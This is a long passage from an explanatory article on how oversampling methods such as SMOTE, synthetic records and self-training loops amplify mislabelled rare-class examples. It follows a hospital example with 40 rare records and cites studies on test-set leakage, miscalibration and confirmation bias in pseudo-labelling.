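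In the mirror-image simulation, the procedure had 2,000 fresh validation cases per class. It usually chose a multiplier close to 0, and often exactly 0, so it correctly rejected the generated data. In another simulation, with two measurements, the procedure beat full balancing at every size from 10 to 500 rare records, but there the generator's error lay in a direction that changing the amount of generated data can correct.

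Ma and Zhang also tested the procedure on 50,857 adult admissions in MIMIC-III, a US intensive care database. They predicted death in hospital, sepsis and septic shock from ten vital signs and laboratory values. Without rebalancing, one standard classifier, logistic regression, had an excess risk of 0.38 for death, 0.57 for sepsis and 0.78 for septic shock, the rarest of the three.

The best multiplier varied with the outcome, the generator and the classifier. When a support vector machine was used to predict deaths, the best multiplier was often only 0.4 to 0.6. The multiplier chosen by validation matched the best one tried, within the margin of uncertainty. All four generators interpolated between patients or added noise to their records, so the results do not cover cases written by a language model. The sepsis labels came from diagnosis codes, and if some codes were wrong, validation against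 them would favour models that reproduce the errors.

These tasks had between 2,585 and 5,789 positive cases. With only 40, each of the five parts would contain eight. If a model detected 70% of the 40, the standard error of that rate would be about 7 percentage points, so small differences between multipliers could easily be noise. Validation might still reveal an amount of generated data that ruins the model, but it could hardly distinguish a multiplier of 0.8 from one of 1.2.

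The wrong record is also used for validation, where it makes up an eighth of the rare cases in its part of the data. If that patient really has a common illness, an amount of generated data scores higher on that part when it leads the model to misdiagnose the patient with the rare one. Ma and Zhang suggest repeating the procedure with different splits when the results are noisy. Repetition reduces the effect of any one split but adds no patients, and they list noisy or limited validation data as an open problem.

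Hassanat and colleagues measured how misleading a small set of real cases can be for judging artificial records. For each artificial record, their test finds the nearest real record that the generator has not used. It counts the artificial record as invalid if that neighbour belongs to the common class. They checked the test on real rare records. With only 35 rare records held back from the generator, the test overstated the invalid share by 28 percentage points on a diabetes data set and by 53 on a set of emails. Common records were the nearest neighbours partly because there were so few rare ones. With a few hundred rare records held back, the test overstated the invalid share by at most 2 points.

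Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias-Corrected Data Synthesis for Imbalanced Learning*, avoid using up rare records by estimating the generator's bias from how much it distorts common records, which are plentiful. They then use this estimate to correct the loss on the rare class. In their tests on real data, the correction helped most when the distortion was appreciable. It relies on the generator distorting both classes in a similar way, which is doubtful for language models because they fabricate more about rare subjects.

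## What does oversampling do to mislabelled examples?

SMOTE, the Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique, is the standard way to interpolate between rare records. Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002) proposed it because exact copies led decision trees to draw tiny regions around individual minority examples, and they wanted larger regions that would also cover new cases. This helps when every label is right, but SMOTE also enlarges the region around a wrong label.

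SMOTE is now used far beyond computer science. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) counted 34,416 works that cite the original paper. In a random sample of 289 applications, 37% were medical or public-health models.

SMOTE has four steps:

1. Pick a minority example as the seed.
2. Find its five nearest neighbours among the other minority examples.
3. Choose one of the five at random.
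4. Place a new point at a random position on the straight line between the two, and give it the minority label.

In symbols, new point = seed + λ × (neighbour − seed), where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. Chawla and colleagues give the example of a seed at (6, 4) with a neighbour at (4, 3). If λ is 0.5, the new point is (5, 3.5). Their pseudo-code, unlike their description, draws a separate λ for each measurement, so the point can land anywhere in the rectangle with the two records at opposite corners.

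None of the steps looks at the majority class, so SMOTE will draw a line straight through a crowd of common patients.

### A line of false patients

Suppose the hospital records two measurements per patient. Common patients score below 5 on both, and the 39 genuine rare patients cluster around (7, 7). The fortieth record labelled rare is at (2, 2) and belongs to a common patient. Its five nearest neighbours among the records labelled rare are all in the cluster.

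To balance the classes, 248 new records have to be generated from each rare one. Those generated from the mislabelled record fall roughly on the line from (2, 2) to (7, 7). For example, λ = 0.2 gives (3, 3) and λ = 0.4 gives (4, 4). Every point with λ below 0.6 falls among the common patients, so one wrong label produces about 149 false rare patients.

Plain copying would have put all 249 records at (2, 2), where they outnumber the 30 matching common patients and raise the estimated risk to 89%. SMOTE spreads the false records along the line from (2, 2) to (5, 5), with about 50 in each fifth. If each fifth also contains 30 common patients, the estimated risk is about 62% along the whole line. The error at (2, 2) is smaller than with copying, but it now also affects patients who don't resemble the mislabelled one.

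An isolated wrong record affects new points mostly when it is the seed, because genuine rare patients have closer neighbours to pair with. When wrong records lie near correct ones, SMOTE tends to interpolate with the wrong records as well, according to *Minimum Enclosing Ball Synthetic Minority Oversampling Technique from a Geometric Perspective* (2024). A wrong record is also chosen as a neighbour more often when the class is tiny. With six rare records, each has the other five as its neighbours, so a single wrong record takes part in a third of all the new points.

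Sakho, Malherbe and Scornet (2024) prove in *Do we need rebalancing strategies?* that SMOTE with its default setting gets closer to simply copying existing examples as the minority class grows, but few rare domains have enough records for this to matter.

### Do the new points belong to the rare class?

SMOTE can produce mislabelled examples even when all the original labels are right. Chawla and colleagues noticed this themselves in data from a simulation of a can being crushed. Some of the synthetic points could fall beneath the can's surface, where nothing belonged to the rare class.

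Twenty years later, in *Stop Oversampling for Class Imbalance Learning*, Hassanat, Tarawneh and colleagues (2022) tried to count such points for 72 methods. They used an early form of the nearest-neighbour test that appears in their 2026 paper. They hid some majority examples, oversampled the remaining data, then put the hidden examples back. They counted a synthetic point as wrong if the closest real example, including the seeds, belonged to the majority.

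The Yeast4 data set has 51 minority and 1,433 majority examples. With a tenth of the majority hidden, a SMOTE variant called DSMOTE generated 1,239 points, of which 14 were wrong. Plain SMOTE got 463 wrong, or 37%, and a method called CCR got 1,048 of 1,240 wrong. The ranking did not hold on other data. On a set of vehicle measurements with a quarter of the majority hidden, 64% of DSMOTE's points were wrong.

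The review concludes that developers should avoid oversampling in sensitive applications, which is a strong conclusion to draw from four small data sets and a test that can also reject genuine minority examples. The test also misses errors that come from a mislabelled seed. An exact copy of a mislabelled record passes because it is at zero distance from the original, which carries the minority label.

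### Tests with deliberately wrong labels, and filters

A more direct test is to corrupt some labels on purpose. In *GK-SMOTE*, Miraj, Huang and colleagues (2025) flipped labels in both directions in 27 public data sets, at rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. They report that their own oversampler, GK-SMOTE, did better than the existing ones they tested on three measures that take both classes into account.

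The test sets also had flipped labels, which makes the result hard to interpret. If 30% of the minority labels in a test set are false, a model that classifies every case correctly will appear to miss 30% of the minority cases. The experiment therefore measures agreement with partly wrong labels, and a method could score higher by reproducing the errors.

GK-SMOTE filters the seeds before it generates anything, discarding any minority example whose nearest neighbours all belong to the majority. It then makes more points where minority examples are dense. In the hospital example, the record at (2, 2) has only common patients around it, so the filter removes it and the line of false patients never appears.

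*QC-SMOTE* (Upman and Gowda, 2026) takes a softer approach. It generates few or no new points from isolated seeds, and it tries several positions for each new point, rejecting those too close to the majority. If no position is good enough, it copies a trustworthy record. Across 30 data sets, it had the best average scores of the methods compared. However, Intharah and colleagues found that the QC-SMOTE paper took its baseline figures from an earlier paper. They also found that 68 of 69 studies proposing a method reported their own as the best, so a win reported by a method's inventors is weak evidence that the method is better.

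Independent evidence for filters is mixed. Intharah and colleagues describe a benchmark by Kovács of 85 oversamplers on 104 data sets, in which two of the ten best methods clean the data after generating points. The ten scored almost the same, with averages between 0.901 and 0.904. In the 2022 review, cleaning did not reduce the share of wrong points on Yeast4, which was 37% with SMOTE alone, 37% when one common filter was added, and 42% with another.

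The main objection to filters in medicine is that a patient with an unusual form of a rare disease may also be surrounded by patients from the common class. *Data Balancing Strategies* (2025) warns that aggressive filtering may remove legitimate variety. The two measurements alone are not enough to distinguish a mislabelled record at (2, 2) from a correct but atypical one. A genetic test might be enough, but the filter doesn't have that data. In a class of 40, removing three or four atypical patients could delete a whole subtype.

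Confidence-weighted sampling, which trains more often on cases the model is unsure about, can favour wrong labels, as boosting can. This is because rare and wrong labels behave alike in training, as Song, Kim and Lee (2024) note in *Toward Robustness in Multi-label Classification*. Their method, BalanceMix, favours images whose labels belong to classes on which the model's average confidence is low, so an odd label does not attract extra weight by itself.

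BalanceMix also sorts labels by how well they fit the model's predictions. It keeps a label that fits well compared with others of its class, reverses a poorly fitting one if the model is confident that it is wrong, and gives the rest less weight. Song and colleagues report that it outperformed earlier methods on three image benchmarks. With only 40 examples of a class, though, the model's confidence is not very reliable, and the method could reverse an atypical patient's correct label.

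### Relatives on both sides of the test

Suppose the hospital copies each rare record until it appears 249 times, and only then sets aside a fifth of the data for testing. About 50 copies of every rare record end up in the test set and about 199 in the training set. The model is then tested on rare cases it has already seen, which inflates its score, a problem known as test-set leakage.

Oversampling also hides wrong labels when copies of the same example end up in both the training and test sets. If the test set contains 50 copies of a case with a false diagnosis, a model that has memorised that diagnosis is scored as correct on all 50, while a model that gives the right diagnosis is scored as wrong on all of them.

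SMOTE leaks in a similar way because its synthetic points lie close to the real ones they are made from. Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data* with 10,000 points of noise, labelling a tenth of them positive at random so that there was nothing to learn. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The AUC was 0.48 when they applied SMOTE after splitting the data and 0.95 when they applied it before.

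Vandewiele and colleagues then turned to published research on premature birth. A public database holds recordings of electrical activity in the uterus from 300 pregnancies, 38 of which ended early. Many studies had reported near-perfect predictions from these recordings. The researchers rebuilt eleven studies that appeared to have oversampled before splitting the data, and could come close to the published scores only by oversampling before splitting too. The table shows the six that reported an AUC for all recordings. ADASYN is a variant of SMOTE that makes more points around difficult examples.

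| Model and oversampler | Published AUC | Rebuilt, oversampled before split | Rebuilt, oversampled after split | Rebuilt, no oversampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, SMOTE | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| AdaBoost, SMOTE | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Random forest, SMOTE | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Support vector machine, ADASYN | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Neural network, SMOTE | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
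| Quadratic discriminant analysis, ADASYN | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

Correctly applied oversampling still beat no oversampling in all six, by 0.02 to 0.11. With 38 premature births, much of that could be chance.

The recordings may contain little useful information. In *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction*, Adetunji (2026) guarded against a related leak, in which segments of one patient's recording end up in both the training and test sets. The AUC was 0.514 for recordings made up to 26 weeks of pregnancy and 0.469 for later ones, both close to the chance level of 0.5.

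Resampling the whole data set before splitting it is still a common mistake. Intharah and colleagues read 110 applications of SMOTE in full and found that 46 had made this mistake. Another 23 did not say when they had resampled. Adjusting for the growth of the literature, the team estimates that 37% of applications make the mistake, plus or minus about 11 percentage points, and it found no clear decline over time.

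The remedy is to split the data first and oversample only the training part, repeating this for every split in cross-validation. Keeping related points together when splitting afterwards is harder, because each SMOTE point is made from two original examples, which may belong on different sides of the split. Anyone who receives an already expanded data set needs a record of which original examples each synthetic one came from.

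### Overstated risks

Even with correct labels and a clean split, a model trained on balanced data learns that the rare outcome is as common as the alternative. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) measured the consequences on ten clinical data sets covering 605,842 patients.

One of the ten contained patients with chest pain, of whom 11.1% had obstructed coronary arteries, or one for every eight without. Balancing the classes by copying the rarer cases should therefore multiply every patient's predicted odds by eight. A patient with an 11% risk would be told 50%, and one with a 5% risk about 30%. Andersen and colleagues report how far the predicted log-odds must shift to match actual outcomes. The shift was −2.08 for a logistic regression trained on copies and −2.05 with SMOTE, which closely matches the expected eightfold increase, since the natural logarithm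 of eight is 2.08. The AUC was 0.76 with or without either method, so the model ranked patients as well as before but greatly overstated their risk.

Across all the data sets and models, neither copying nor SMOTE improved the ranking. The Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome, typically rose by 0.029 to 0.080 depending on the method. A lower score is better, and some of the original models scored below 0.03.

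Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, partly defends SMOTE. In two kinds of tree-based model on five data sets, SMOTE raised the average gap between predicted and observed risk by only 0.009. Discarding common records increased the gap far more, from 0.008 to 0.395 on the most imbalanced set. Recalibration, which adjusts a trained model's probabilities to match observed frequencies, reduced the gap by up to 66% and barely affected the ranking.

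As with other generated records, dividing the odds by a fixed factor does not correct the probabilities after SMOTE. Liu attributes this to SMOTE changing the shape of the rare class as well as its size. A result from Andersen and colleagues illustrates this, using a survey in which 4% of people had undiagnosed diabetes. Balancing the classes should raise the log odds by about 3.2. For one tree-based model, the shift needed to undo this was −3.27 after copying but only −1.81 after SMOTE, so dividing the odds by the expected factor would have overcorrected the SMOTE model.

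Recalibration may not always repair the damage either. Intharah and colleagues cite simulations by Carriero and others in which some of the distortion remained. Recalibration also needs real rare cases with correct labels, and a hospital with 40 such cases has few to spare.

### Changing the weights or the threshold instead

A developer can often get the benefit of oversampling without creating any data, by training on the original data and lowering the probability threshold for raising an alarm. Intharah and colleagues compared SMOTE with no resampling across 636 combinations of data set and model. SMOTE scored higher in 83.5% of the comparisons on G-mean, which combines the share of each class that a model classifies correctly and depends heavily on the threshold. On AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, SMOTE scored higher in 49.7%. With two strong tree-based models, tuning the threshold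 on the original data gave a G-mean about 0.04 higher than using SMOTE.

The evidence for SMOTE comes mainly from weaker models. Chawla and colleagues found that it worked better than moving the threshold of a single decision tree, but they tested this on only one data set. In Kovács's benchmark, SMOTE raised the average AUC of support vector machines from 0.857 to 0.900, a gain that no change of threshold could produce. Strong models seem to benefit less from SMOTE, and it can make them perform worse. Intharah and colleagues also tested TabPFN-3.5, a recent model pre-trained on artificial tables, on 38 tasks. SMOTE lowered its AUC by a median of 0.017 and made its probabilities less accurate.

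Another alternative is to weight the rare class more heavily. In the same tests, with strong models, its results did not differ from SMOTE's on any of four measures. Weighting adds no records, so it creates no line of false patients and no synthetic records that could leak into the test set. But the hospital's mislabelled record still counts 249 times. Lowering that record's weight would help, but nobody knows which record it is.

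Moving the threshold also leaves the wrong label in place. To treat both classes equally, the hospital would raise an alarm at any risk above 0.4%, the rare class's natural share. A patient who looks just like the mislabelled one has an estimated risk of 3% without balancing, so they still trigger a false alarm. A patient at (4, 4) does not, because no rare record lies there. The doctor who checks the alarm sees a risk of 3% instead of the 89% estimated with balancing.

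## How does a model reinforce its own mistakes?

Suppose the hospital also holds 100,000 records of similar patients with no recorded diagnosis. The developer trains a model on the 10,000 labelled records, uses it to label the other 100,000, and trains a new model on all 110,000. This method, called self-training, can spread one wrong label further than copying does.

The labelled data contains 31 records that look the same, including the mislabelled patient's. The other 30 have the correct, common label. About 310 of the unlabelled records should look the same too. If the developer balanced the classes by copying rare records, the first model gives each of these patients an 89% chance of having the rare disease, so it assigns all 310 a false pseudo-label. In the next round, 311 of the 341 matching records have the rare label, and the estimated risk is 91% even if the developer stops copying.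 If the model also labels the roughly 390 genuine new cases correctly, about 42% of the records in the rare class are now mislabelled, up from 2.5%.

Without balancing, the first model estimates the risk at 3% and gives all 310 records the common label. The next model trains on 341 matching records, only one of which has the rare label, so its estimate drops to 0.3%. The same loop entrenches the error if the first estimate is above 50% and nearly erases it if the estimate is below 50%.

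### Confirmation bias

*The Role of Pseudo-Labels in Self-Training Linear Classifiers* (Takahashi, 2022) traces self-training back to 1965, and its use with deep networks, called pseudo-labelling, to 2013. The main danger is confirmation bias. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) defines this as a network fitting its own incorrect pseudo-labels, which makes it more confident in them and harder to correct.

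One experiment used a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with most of the labels hidden. With 4,000 real labels, a network also trained on plain pseudo-labels (its own predictions treated as labels) misclassified 11.4% of new images, compared with 19.3% for a network trained on the real labels alone. With 500 real labels, the error rates were 52.4% and 43.6%. Pseudo-labels therefore helped when real labels were plentiful but seem to have hurt when they were scarce. The comparison is rough because the networks without pseudo-labels had extra protection against overfitting.

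The network learned from batches of 100 images, and with 500 real labels, only about one image per batch had one. Requiring at least 16 real labels per batch cut the error from 52.4% to 35.1%. Adding mixup, which blends pairs of images and, unlike SMOTE, their labels, cut it to 13.7%. Repeating real examples can thus counteract confirmation bias, but with 64 real labels per batch, the error rose again to 19.4%. Repeating the hospital's real examples would also repeat its one wrong label.

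### Drift towards the easy classes

Pseudo-labels can become unbalanced even when the data are balanced. In *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained FixMatch, a popular pseudo-labelling method, on four labelled photographs from each of ten classes and a balanced set of unlabelled photographs. Its pseudo-labels still favoured some classes throughout training, partly because it kept mistaking certain classes for similar ones, such as ships for planes. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, assigned more than 3,500 images to a class that contained about a third as many.

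According to Wang and colleagues, a model almost never corrects a wrong pseudo-label on a confusing image. They also found that the problem is worse when the unlabelled data are unbalanced, because models tend to give rare examples a common label. In the hospital, a model trained without balancing could mislabel many of the 390 genuine cases this way. The usual precaution is to keep only high-confidence pseudo-labels, but a stricter threshold can make the imbalance worse.

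Their own remedy adjusts each class's score by how often the model has recently predicted that class:

adjusted score = score − λ × log(average predicted probability)

The average probability of a neglected class is small, so its logarithm is strongly negative and subtracting it raises the class's score. The constant λ sets the strength of the correction. The correction improved accuracy considerably on several image benchmarks, including unbalanced ones. But the formula doesn't account for how common a class really is, so it could also raise the score of a rare disease that the model already predicts often enough.

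Confirmation bias grows abruptly rather than steadily as labels run out. Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2022), in *Training from a Better Start Point*, trained a small network on artificial data with two classes. The final pseudo-labels were almost equally accurate with 5, 10 or 20 real labels per class, but much less accurate with two. The network corrected few of its errors after the first 25 of 200 training steps, and better pseudo-labels, obtained by grouping similar examples, helped most at the start. Each artificial example had only two measurements. A disease that shows up in dozens of measurements would probably need many more labels before the first pseudo-labels were reliable, so the hospital's 40 rare records may not be enough.

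### How errors add up over the rounds

A simple equation shows when the errors level off and when they keep growing. It is an illustration and does not come from any of these studies. Let e be the share of training labels that are wrong in one round:

next e = a × e + b

Here b is the share of labels that are newly wrong in each round regardless of earlier mistakes, and a is the number of wrong labels that each current one causes in the next round. If a is below 1, the error rate e settles at b/(1 − a). With b at 2%, it settles at 4% when a is 0.5 and at 20% when a is 0.9.

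That level does not depend on the starting error rate, because each round multiplies the remaining distance to it by a. Correcting the hospital's wrong record before the first round would therefore reduce errors for a while, but it would change the final level only if it also lowered a or b. If a is 1 or more, there is no such level. With a at 1.1 and b at 2%, an initial error rate of 2.5% grows to 38% after ten rounds.

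Real data can stop this growth. Suppose half of the training labels in every round come from the original records, of which 2.5% are wrong. The equation then becomes next e = 0.55 × e + 2.25%, and e settles at 5%. Arazo sets a minimum number of real labels per batch, which works in much the same way.

In practice, a is not constant. The hospital's wrong label produced 310 more in the first round, but then no similar patients remained. Experiments also differ in whether errors increase or decrease over successive rounds. In *Segmentation with mixed supervision* (2021), a network outlined parts of the heart in scans, and its results got worse with each round of self-training. Each round started from a newly initialised network, so the errors must have passed through the labels rather than the network's parameters. *FlexSSL* (2023) reports that the accuracy of ordinary self-training began high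 and then declined when little information was missing from the data, but rose slowly and stayed low when much was missing.

### Why the first rounds often help

*Statistical and Algorithmic Insights for Semi-supervised Learning with Self-training* (2020) treats self-training as repeatedly applying one function to a measure of how closely the model matches the true rule. As in the simpler equation, the process has a fixed point, and further rounds help only if there is enough unlabelled data. *Self-Training* (2022), a survey, describes a proof that self-training comes close to the best possible error if the first model's error is below a threshold. The number of real labels needed to get below that threshold grows in proportion to the number of variables. Takahashi points out that this line of theory assumes balanced classes, so the hospital can take little reassurance from it.

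*Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) explains why errors can first fall and then rise. It studies linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of variables, in cases with more variables than records. The first model learns from real but noisy labels. Each later model learns from new records labelled with the previous model's predictions.

With fewer records than variables, each model can keep only part of what its predecessor had learned. Random noise is spread over all directions in the data, so every round removes much of it. The useful pattern survives better if it lies along a direction in which the records vary a lot. Let s be the variance along that direction, compared with 1 in every other direction, and let τ be the number of variables divided by the number of records, minus 1. After t rounds of self-training, the share of the pattern that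 remains is:

(s / (s + τ))^(t + 1)

Each round divides the initial noise by 1 + τ. The table applies the full formulas of Wu and colleagues to two made-up cases with twice as many variables as records (τ = 1) and a noise variance of 10. In both cases, a model that had forgotten the whole pattern would have an error of 25.

| Rounds of self-training | Error, strong pattern (s = 25) | Error, weak pattern (s = 2) |
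|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.1 | 15.6 |
| 1 | 5.2 | 15.3 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 16.7 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 21.5 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 24.5 |

Five rounds remove most of the error for the strong pattern, while the weak pattern barely improves in the first round and has nearly disappeared after ten. The signs of a rare disease vary in only a few patients, so they would usually add little to the overall variance and behave like the weak pattern. A developer who chose the number of rounds by average accuracy could stop when the model is best at common diseases and lose the signs of the rare one.

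The noise in this theory is random, but a systematic mistake behaves differently. If many records share the same mistake and it lies along a strong direction, it survives as well as a real pattern does, because each round treats everything along that direction the same way. The theory also assumes normally distributed data and a linear model, and Wu and colleagues tested it only on simulated data.

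Takahashi's own calculations cover classification and use a method from statistical physics that usually gives correct predictions but is not a rigorous proof. Self-training improved a linear classifier despite wrong pseudo-labels, and with nearly balanced classes it did almost as well as training on the true labels. With strongly unbalanced classes, it still beat using the labelled data alone but fell well short of true labels, because the classifier's constant term, which sets its overall leaning towards one class, got out of proportion to its other weights. Two changes nearly closed the gap: keeping the constant at its initial value, and starting with pseudo-labels that express uncertainty and making them more definite over time.

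### Filtering a model's own answers

Language models are now trained on their own answers in a similar loop. In *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*, Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025) studied two models that solve math problems that include pictures. In each round, both models answered about 7,200 training questions, 8 or 16 times each. A program discarded the responses whose final answer didn't match the answer key. The team then trained each original model on its remaining responses, and the resulting models wrote the answers for the next round.

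Five rounds with 8 attempts per question raised Qwen2-VL-7B's average score on three tests from 31.18% to 40.98%, with most of the improvement in the early rounds. On one test, the model scored 3.89 points higher with 16 attempts than with 4 after the first round, but 0.39 points lower after the fifth.

The filter discards wrong answers, but it shifts the training data towards easy questions. A question the model always solves contributes eight examples, while one it solves once contributes one. The original questions were spread fairly evenly over five difficulty levels, but in the self-generated data the easiest level made up 51.1% and the hardest about 1.5%. The share of questions the model always got right grew from round to round, which Guo and colleagues call the Matthew effect, after the idea that the rich get richer.

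By the fifth round, responses to the hardest questions were also 56.5% shorter than in the first and had become the shortest of all. Some responses in the self-generated data gave an answer with no reasoning.

The researchers tried four ways of rebalancing the data:

- **Clipping** keeps at most four correct responses to each question.
- **Repetition** copies the correct responses until every question with at least one appears 8 or 16 times, as often as the model attempted it.
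- **Extra attempts** gives the model one more try for every wrong response, so harder questions get more tries.
- **Guided attempts** restarts the model partway through a successful response to a question that it seldom solves.

The table shows average scores after the last round, in percent.

| Method | Qwen2-VL-7B, 8 attempts | Qwen2-VL-7B, 16 attempts | InternVL2.5-4B, 8 attempts | InternVL2.5-4B, 16 attempts |
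|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-improvement | 31.18 | 31.18 | 41.66 | 41.66 |
| Plain self-improvement | 40.98 | 41.36 | 48.32 | 49.60 |
| Clipping | 41.78 | 42.43 | 49.36 | 47.94 |
| Repetition | 42.78 | 42.28 | 49.99 | 51.86 |
| Extra attempts | 42.47 | 41.96 | 49.11 | 49.08 |
| Guided attempts | 42.33 | 43.94 | 50.84 | 50.03 |

Repetition and guided attempts beat plain self-improvement in all four settings, and the other two methods beat it in three. These gains are small compared with the benefit of self-improvement itself. The three tests have 3,325 questions in total, so chance could account for differences of about a point.

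### Copying a lucky guess

Repetition carries a risk that Guo and colleagues did not test. The filter checks only the final answer, so a response with faulty reasoning can pass if it ends on the right option. When a model guesses blindly among four options, eight attempts include at least one correct answer 90% of the time (1 − 0.75⁸), and 16 attempts do so 99% of the time. About 27% of the time, exactly one of the eight guesses is right, and repetition then copies that response eight times.

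Suppose the model can solve 100 questions and guesses on another 100. With plain self-improvement and eight attempts per question, the first group contributes 800 correct responses and the second about 200, so lucky guesses make up 20% of the training data. Their share would rise to about 30% with extra attempts and about 33% with clipping. Repetition would raise it to about 47%, because about 90 of the guessed questions would appear eight times each. Guided attempts could cause a subtler problem, since each new response would reuse the opening steps of an old one that may have been right by luck.

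The experiments give only indirect evidence on this. In one test, the team pooled Qwen's responses from all five rounds, 80 per question, and trained on them. The average score was 41.33% without repetition and 39.00% with it. Guo and colleagues suspect that excessive repetition caused the drop, but their data do not show whether the problem was too many copies or faulty ones. In another variant, dropping responses that contained no reasoning raised the average from 42.87% to 44.19%. However, when GPT-4.1 sorted Qwen's wrong test answers by type of error, there were about as many logical errors with repetition (222) as with plain self-improvement (216). That count excludes right answers with bad reasoning, so it would miss lucky guesses.

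Lucky guesses are less likely in diagnosis, where a model must name one of thousands of diseases. A wrong answer key is the greater danger. Suppose a record carries a false diagnosis and a competent model gives that diagnosis in only 5% of its attempts. The filter would reject the correct responses and keep the false ones. With eight attempts, plain self-improvement would produce an average of 0.4 training examples from this record, compared with eight from a correct record that the model always solves. The model's own knowledge would therefore limit the error. Repeating accepted responses to fill a quota of eight would raise the average to about 2.7, because a third of such records would yield at least one false response to repeat.

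### Right answers with wrong explanations

Guo's results show that models can tolerate some bad reasoning in their training data. The filter must have let through some lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, and scores still rose by almost ten points. But the tests, like the filter, checked only final answers, so they could not show whether the reasoning had become worse.

Xu (2026), in *A Cost That Practice Accuracy Hides*, looked for this kind of hidden damage. Xu invented a battery that obeys two made-up rules, so no model could know them beforehand. A model with 2 billion parameters answered 128 practice questions while given the rules. Xu then trained the model on its correct answers and tested it without the rules.

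In one variant, the model also saw a worked solution while writing its answers. The resulting training answers were shorter and took less computation to produce. On questions like those in the training data but with new numbers, both versions got 87.5% right. On questions that required applying the same rule twice in a row, the version without worked solutions got 58.3% right, and the version with them got 23.6%. Longer training and a second set of generated answers reduced the gap. In one comparison it fell to 6.2 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

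The version trained with worked solutions also referred to a worked solution or rule sheet in 76–85% of its later answers, although it no longer had either. A clinical model trained on explanations written with access to the diagnosis might similarly cite findings that nobody had given it.

In a separate part of the study, the model first wrote explanations of the rules and trained on those that passed a check. About 37% of the accepted texts contained a wrong explanation. After two passes through these texts and two through the practice answers, the model got 47.9% of the basic questions right. It got 63.5% right after four passes through the practice answers alone, and 8.3% after two. The flawed explanations seem to have taught the model something, though less than correct practice answers would have. Xu did not compare them with correct explanations, so the effect of the errors is unknown.

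Another side effect appeared in a separate part of the experiment, where the model trained only on answers written from the rule sheet. Twelve test questions concerned a component whose rule nobody had supplied, so the correct answer was "undetermined". The original model gave that answer to 4 of the 12. After six passes of training, it gave that answer to none and usually applied a rule for something else. This is probably because every practice question had a definite answer. A model that had stopped answering "undetermined" would be dangerous in medicine, but this result rests on 12 questions, two training runs and one small model in an invented domain.

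Xu also describes a 2026 experiment by Lee and others in which every training answer was correct. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B on the model's own reasoning. The version trained on reasoning written with the correct answer in view and an instruction to reach it scored 16.2 points lower on a mathematics benchmark than the version trained on reasoning written without the answer. When the answer was visible but the instruction was neutral, the score fell by only about one point. The harm seems to have come mostly from asking the model to justify a given conclusion. A developer who asks a model to explain the diagnosis on file makes the same request, and if that diagnosis is wrong, the model may write a persuasive case for it.

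None of these experiments varied the share of faulty reasoning while keeping everything else the same. They show that training can succeed with some faulty reasoning in the data, but not how much is safe.

### Loops without an answer key

In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) discuss loops in which one model writes questions, answers them and judges the answers without an answer key. Such loops often improve for a few rounds and then stall or get worse, and in one case the model drifted towards trivial questions. Some developers regularly recalibrate the judging with correct answers from outside. Liu and colleagues warn that performance can fall rapidly without these answers.

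They argue that such a loop can only rework information already in the model's parameters. It may still make progress by turning that information into a form that is easier to learn from, but anything new has to come from outside. For example, a model with no information about a rare disease can't gain any from its own output.

Their test of healthy training data is whether its learnable information increases. This is roughly the amount of reusable pattern that a model of a given size can extract from the data, excluding whatever appears random to that model. The measure does not distinguish true patterns from false ones. If the hospital's model always gives the rare label to patients who resemble the mislabelled one, its labels follow a regular rule that the next model can easily learn. The data could therefore pass this test while the mistake became more firmly established.

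Self-judging also relies on checking being easier than solving, as it often is in mathematics and programming. Liu and colleagues suggest that in healthcare, checking may be harder than solving. A doctor can name a likely diagnosis within minutes, but confirming it may take a genetic test. A model that judges its own diagnoses has no such test.

### Leaving out the rarest examples

A developer can also limit the damage by not amplifying the most unusual examples. *Balancing Representations by Identifying and Generating Under-represented Data* (Laitenberger, Kataoka and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with BRIDGE, a method for collections of unlabelled images. BRIDGE uses the network being trained to measure how far each image is, on average, from its 100 nearest neighbours. It skips the most isolated 1% and chooses 500 images from the rest of the most isolated quarter. A separate image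 generator makes five variants of each, and the network continues training on the larger set. The generator never changes, so the data are not self-generated, but the network's own measure of rarity determines which images BRIDGE multiplies.

The reason for leaving out the extreme cases is that many are damaged images or ones that the generator cannot vary faithfully. Laitenberger and colleagues express the trade-off as an expected benefit:

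benefit = chance of a faithful variant × its value − chance of an unfaithful variant × its cost

The rarer the image, the more valuable a faithful variant is, but the less likely the generator is to produce one. Suppose an unfaithful variant has a value of −5. If a faithful variant of a moderately rare image has a value of 10 and the generator has a 90% chance of producing one, the expected benefit is 8.5. If a faithful variant of an extremely rare image has a value of 15 but the chance is 40%, the expected benefit is only 3.

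In experiments, choosing images with BRIDGE led to average accuracy 6.6 to 6.8 points higher than choosing them at random, and 7.8 to 8.0 points higher than choosing the rarest, most isolated ones. Choosing the rarest images was therefore about a point worse than choosing at random.

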